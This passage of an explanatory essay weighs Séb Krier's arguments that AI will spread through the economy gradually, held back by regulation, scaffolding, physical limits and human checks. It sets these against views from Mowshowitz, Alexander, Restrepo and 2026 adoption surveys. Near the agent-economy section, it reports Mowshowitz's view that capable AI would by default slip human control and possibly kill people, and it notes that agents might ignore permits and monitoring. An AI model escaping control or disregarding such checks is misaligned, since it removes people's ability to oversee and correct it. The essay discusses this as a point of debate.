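The evidence from Krier's employer, Google DeepMind, is more mixed. The company reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The continued need for people closely matches Krier's point about the human steps that remain.

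On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities and faster release schedule, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

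The two statements are compatible if AI has made it quicker to finish and release new versions without yet making capability grow faster. The pace may also have changed since October. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that could decide between these explanations, and a chief executive has reasons to make new products sound impressive. His remark supports Krier's concession that AI makes model building more efficient, but it is weak evidence of an explosion because he did not say that the loop runs on its own. He also said that people would keep overseeing the process. If Google holds to that, some slow human steps will remain even when AI could do without them.

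## How fast AI will spread through the economy and what slows it

Krier thinks people often confuse faster AI research with faster economic change. A laboratory can double its pace of research and still change little elsewhere until firms, governments and households use its models. In his Technologik essay, he writes that people who predict self-improving AI will soon make society unrecognisable are really describing a whole economy that improves itself, with every physical and human constraint gone. He expects that to take much longer than improving a model.

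### The obstacles he has in mind

Krier says AI's spread is slowed by court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment, political opposition and the odd ways people adopt new products. There are also physical limits, because however good robots become, factories have to build them and power stations have to supply their electricity. Removing people from every part of the economy would be far harder.

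Krier dismisses as "handwavy" the argument that competition will push firms past these obstacles. The argument is stronger than he allows, at least for private firms. A law firm that drafts a contract in an hour will take clients from one that needs a week. But a court or a planning office has no rivals, and Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he expects the public sector to be slower than the private sector. He said parts of the German and UK governments still use fax machines. Estonia has automated much of its government very well, yet its neighbours have not rushed to copy it.

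Fradkin suggested that new towns could let AI agents represent residents at council meetings, which would show older places the benefits. Krier liked the idea of starting small, but he expects people with a stake in the current system to resist, as planning authorities would if someone tried to make building much easier. He also agreed that agents will spread more slowly if they have to deal with people who don't use them. For example, a scheduling agent is much easier to build for a firm where everyone has one.

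Even so, Krier expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. His argument also applies only to changes that need wide adoption. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI could make cyberattacks or biological weapons much more dangerous well before most of the economy uses it. Krier agreed that these risks are legitimate and separate from his argument.

### Why he thinks scaffolding will last

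Much of the work of adopting AI goes into scaffolding, meaning the software, tools, permissions and procedures that connect a model to a particular job. Fradkin said that many people who expect AGI soon regard scaffolding as temporary, because they think a larger model with more training data will manage without it. Some history supports their view, since general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson".

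Krier thinks scaffolding will stay, though he said he was "definitely not sure". Part of his reason is that if larger models become more expensive and each brings a smaller gain, firms will want to get more out of the models they already have.

His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is practical, specific to a time and place, and not written down. Markets let people act on what they know without reporting it to a planner. Krier used this argument against top-down regulation in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, and in the interview he applied it to AI. He doesn't believe one giant model can guess everything about every business, so something closer to the customer has to adapt the model to local needs.

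Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to schedule operations. A general model may have a lot of information about medicine and scheduling, but not about which surgeons work badly together, so someone has to supply that. The hospital also has to decide who may postpone an operation and who pays if the system makes a mistake.

Krier expects scaffolding to disappear if it is only a thin layer of software that makes a chatbot slightly better. He thinks the lasting kind will have to change as models improve, much as a start-up reorganises when it grows. He also raised Walmart as a counterexample, because it profits from its huge scale without small businesses reselling its goods. Where everyone wants the same thing, one large system may serve them all. But he said even Walmart relies on suppliers, local workers and inventory systems.

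Fradkin objected that most people who use agents seem to use one of two general products, Claude Code or Codex. Krier replied that this is true of software engineers but probably not of most legal departments. He added that both products are themselves scaffolds, which call on other agents and outside tools.

That is a good reason to think scaffolding will exist, but scaffolding only slows adoption if people have to build it. An agent that could read a firm's documents, question its staff and write its own connections to the old software would build much of it itself. Settling permissions and liability would still take time, because someone with authority has to grant the access and accept the risk. Better AI would therefore weaken Krier's argument from local knowledge more than his argument from law.

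### AI agents that hire other agents

Krier concedes that an economy could in principle grow very fast before anyone buys a final product, by reinvesting its surplus in machines that build data centres and robots for other machines.

In his example, a person tells an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Agent A, which runs the research, finds that it needs 100 times more computing power and pays Agent B to build a data centre. B pays Agent C for silicon, copper and steel, and C pays Agent D to build a fusion reactor to power the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars change hands, but 99.9% of the activity is between agents, and no consumer has had to click on an advertisement or change a habit.

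But the agents still have to deal with biology, the law, property rights, power grids and people's judgements about acceptable risk. Researchers have to test the drug on patients, and an Alzheimer's trial has to run long enough to show whether the disease has slowed. The mine and the reactor need land, permits and construction crews, human or robotic. Krier expects some of these steps to speed up, and he thinks such a supply chain would be orders of magnitude more efficient than industry today, though not free of friction.

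Krier also stresses that the whole chain serves a human goal. That affects who benefits, but it doesn't slow anything by itself, because a reactor takes just as long to build no matter who wants it. His case against a sudden takeoff therefore rests on the trials, permits and construction, and AI may shorten some of those. One commenter asked whether the agents might switch to a solar farm if the reactor took too long, and suggested that AI could speed through the thousands of pages of environmental paperwork that delay energy projects. AI could write the pages quickly, but the agency would still have to decide, and opponents could still sue. Krier thinks it is often good that institutions change slowly and amid argument.

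The clinical trials come near the end, after the data centre, the mines and the reactor have added to GDP. An economy could therefore grow extremely fast while patients are still waiting for the cure.

All of this depends on Krier's assumption that AI systems will broadly follow instructions. He doesn't require them to be perfect, because firms already use incentives, monitoring and backup systems to manage employees with interests of their own. In *The Cyborg Era*, he similarly assumes that people would remain the beneficiaries even of an economy run by superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the essay, objects that Krier can't assert this without a reason. Mowshowitz expects that, by default, people would lose control of sufficiently capable AI once it was operating in the economy, and quite likely die, which would make questions about jobs moot.

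Krier's bottlenecks don't answer this objection. Permits and monitoring slow down agents that respect them, and Mowshowitz is worried about agents that might not.

### Why people keep their jobs for a while

In *The Cyborg Era*, Krier argues that a person is worth employing as long as the person and AI together produce more than AI alone. He doubts that a "drop-in worker", an AI able to take over any job without preparation, will arrive suddenly. He compares it to immigration and trade, which have long brought new general intelligences (other people) into economies, always gradually and unevenly. He also doubts that the world will run out of problems to solve, because machines now do almost everything people did in ancient times, yet people want more than ever.

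An employer gains from having a person work with an AI only if the person adds more value than they cost. If an AI produces $100 worth of work an hour alone and $103 with a person checking it, the person must cost less than $3 an hour, including any delay. Mowshowitz similarly says that involving slow humans is not cheap and that firms may need very few of them.

Krier also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still have useful work because the better worker's time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Krier complained to Benzell and Fradkin that AI people respond by asking what happens if the AI is cheaper and better, which misses this point about opportunity cost. But the principle helps workers less as AI becomes more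 plentiful. A firm that can run another copy of its AI for a few cents gives up almost nothing by letting it do the typing. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to a similar argument by David Oks, adds that comparative advantage is compatible with mass displacement because it determines neither wages nor the number of jobs.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models the long run after AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Wages move towards the value of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. That share can fall without wages collapsing if the rest of the economy grows much faster than pay.

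In Restrepo's model, people can keep some supplementary work indefinitely. This points to another problem with Krier's condition that the cyborg era ends only once demand for anything human disappears. If a few people still paid for human musicians, the era would continue by his definition even if workers earned almost none of the national income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that demand for human-made goods will slow the fall in labour's share of income but probably not keep it high, because many other goods will also stay in limited supply.

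Mowshowitz accepts that many people could keep their jobs for much of the 10 to 20 years Krier has in mind, provided humans stay in control of AI. But he expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of that period. He thinks people who lose a job to AI will move to new work, or to work that was not worth paying for before. AI will then take over that work too, faster than many of them can retrain, until it does each new job from the start. Krier's argument doesn't rule this out, since a person can add value in principle and still be out of work for years. Both think it is too early for policies to protect jobs.

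The Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides views on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or more, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it destroys. Krier reasons much like the patient camp but expects the change to take less time, and he shares some of the excited camp's confidence that new wants will create new work.

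### Whether superhuman AI arrives first

Arguments about diffusion usually follow one technology as it spreads. AI may improve so fast that a much stronger system arrives before firms have finished adopting the last one. The blogger Scott Alexander expects this in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he measures two gaps from the day it arrives:

| Gap | Ends when | Alexander's median | His 25% chance |
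|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 10 years | Under 3 years |
| Superhuman | AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years | Under 1 year |

Alexander bases the ten-year figure on a comparison with personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. So far AI has spread faster by nearly every measure. He admits that he also chose the figure to avoid too much criticism from experts on diffusion.

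Krier thinks AI could speed up its own adoption. A firm that buys computers needs technicians, security experts and training for its staff, and AGI could supply all of these. A firm might sign a contract one day, and the AI could start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. This would remove much of the delay he attributes to old software and local knowledge.

Regulation is harder to remove, and Alexander thinks it accounts for almost all of the chance that AI takes more than ten years to spread through the economy. But he notes that regulators have delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years, and that AI can do some kinds of work without government approval.

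Alexander and Krier hardly disagree about this decade. In the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. That is compatible with Krier's doubt about explosive growth before 2030. They differ over whether, in the following decade, a superhuman AI might help courts, regulators and builders work much faster or might have to wait for them.

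### What adoption looked like in 2026

Surveys show that AI use is common but often shallow. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

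Studies of output are more useful because they show at which stage the gains shrink. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under the formula for partly automated work, releases would rise by 30% if coding were 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times faster while everything else stayed the same. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

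Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases either, which supports Krier's complaint that people who forecast AI's effects look at the supply of capabilities and neglect demand.

The effect on the whole economy is small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the stock market boom included. Most of the money goes on imports, which limits the gain to the US. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In the early part of Krier's Alzheimer's example, construction also adds to GDP well before the final product does, although today's builders and investors are still people.

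These figures fit Krier's view, but they would look much the same if the main obstacle were the models' own limitations. An agent that often leaves jobs unfinished needs someone to check its work, and a firm may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. In that case, better models would remove the obstacle without any change in the law or the firm's old software. The high rate of use in computing also fits both explanations, because AI is unusually good at programming and software firms have less old equipment and regulation to deal with than hospitals do.

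Alexander's diffusion gap has not begun, since it starts only when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A system that strong might spread much faster than today's models because it could install itself and would need less checking. But it might spread more slowly if voters and regulators found it more threatening.
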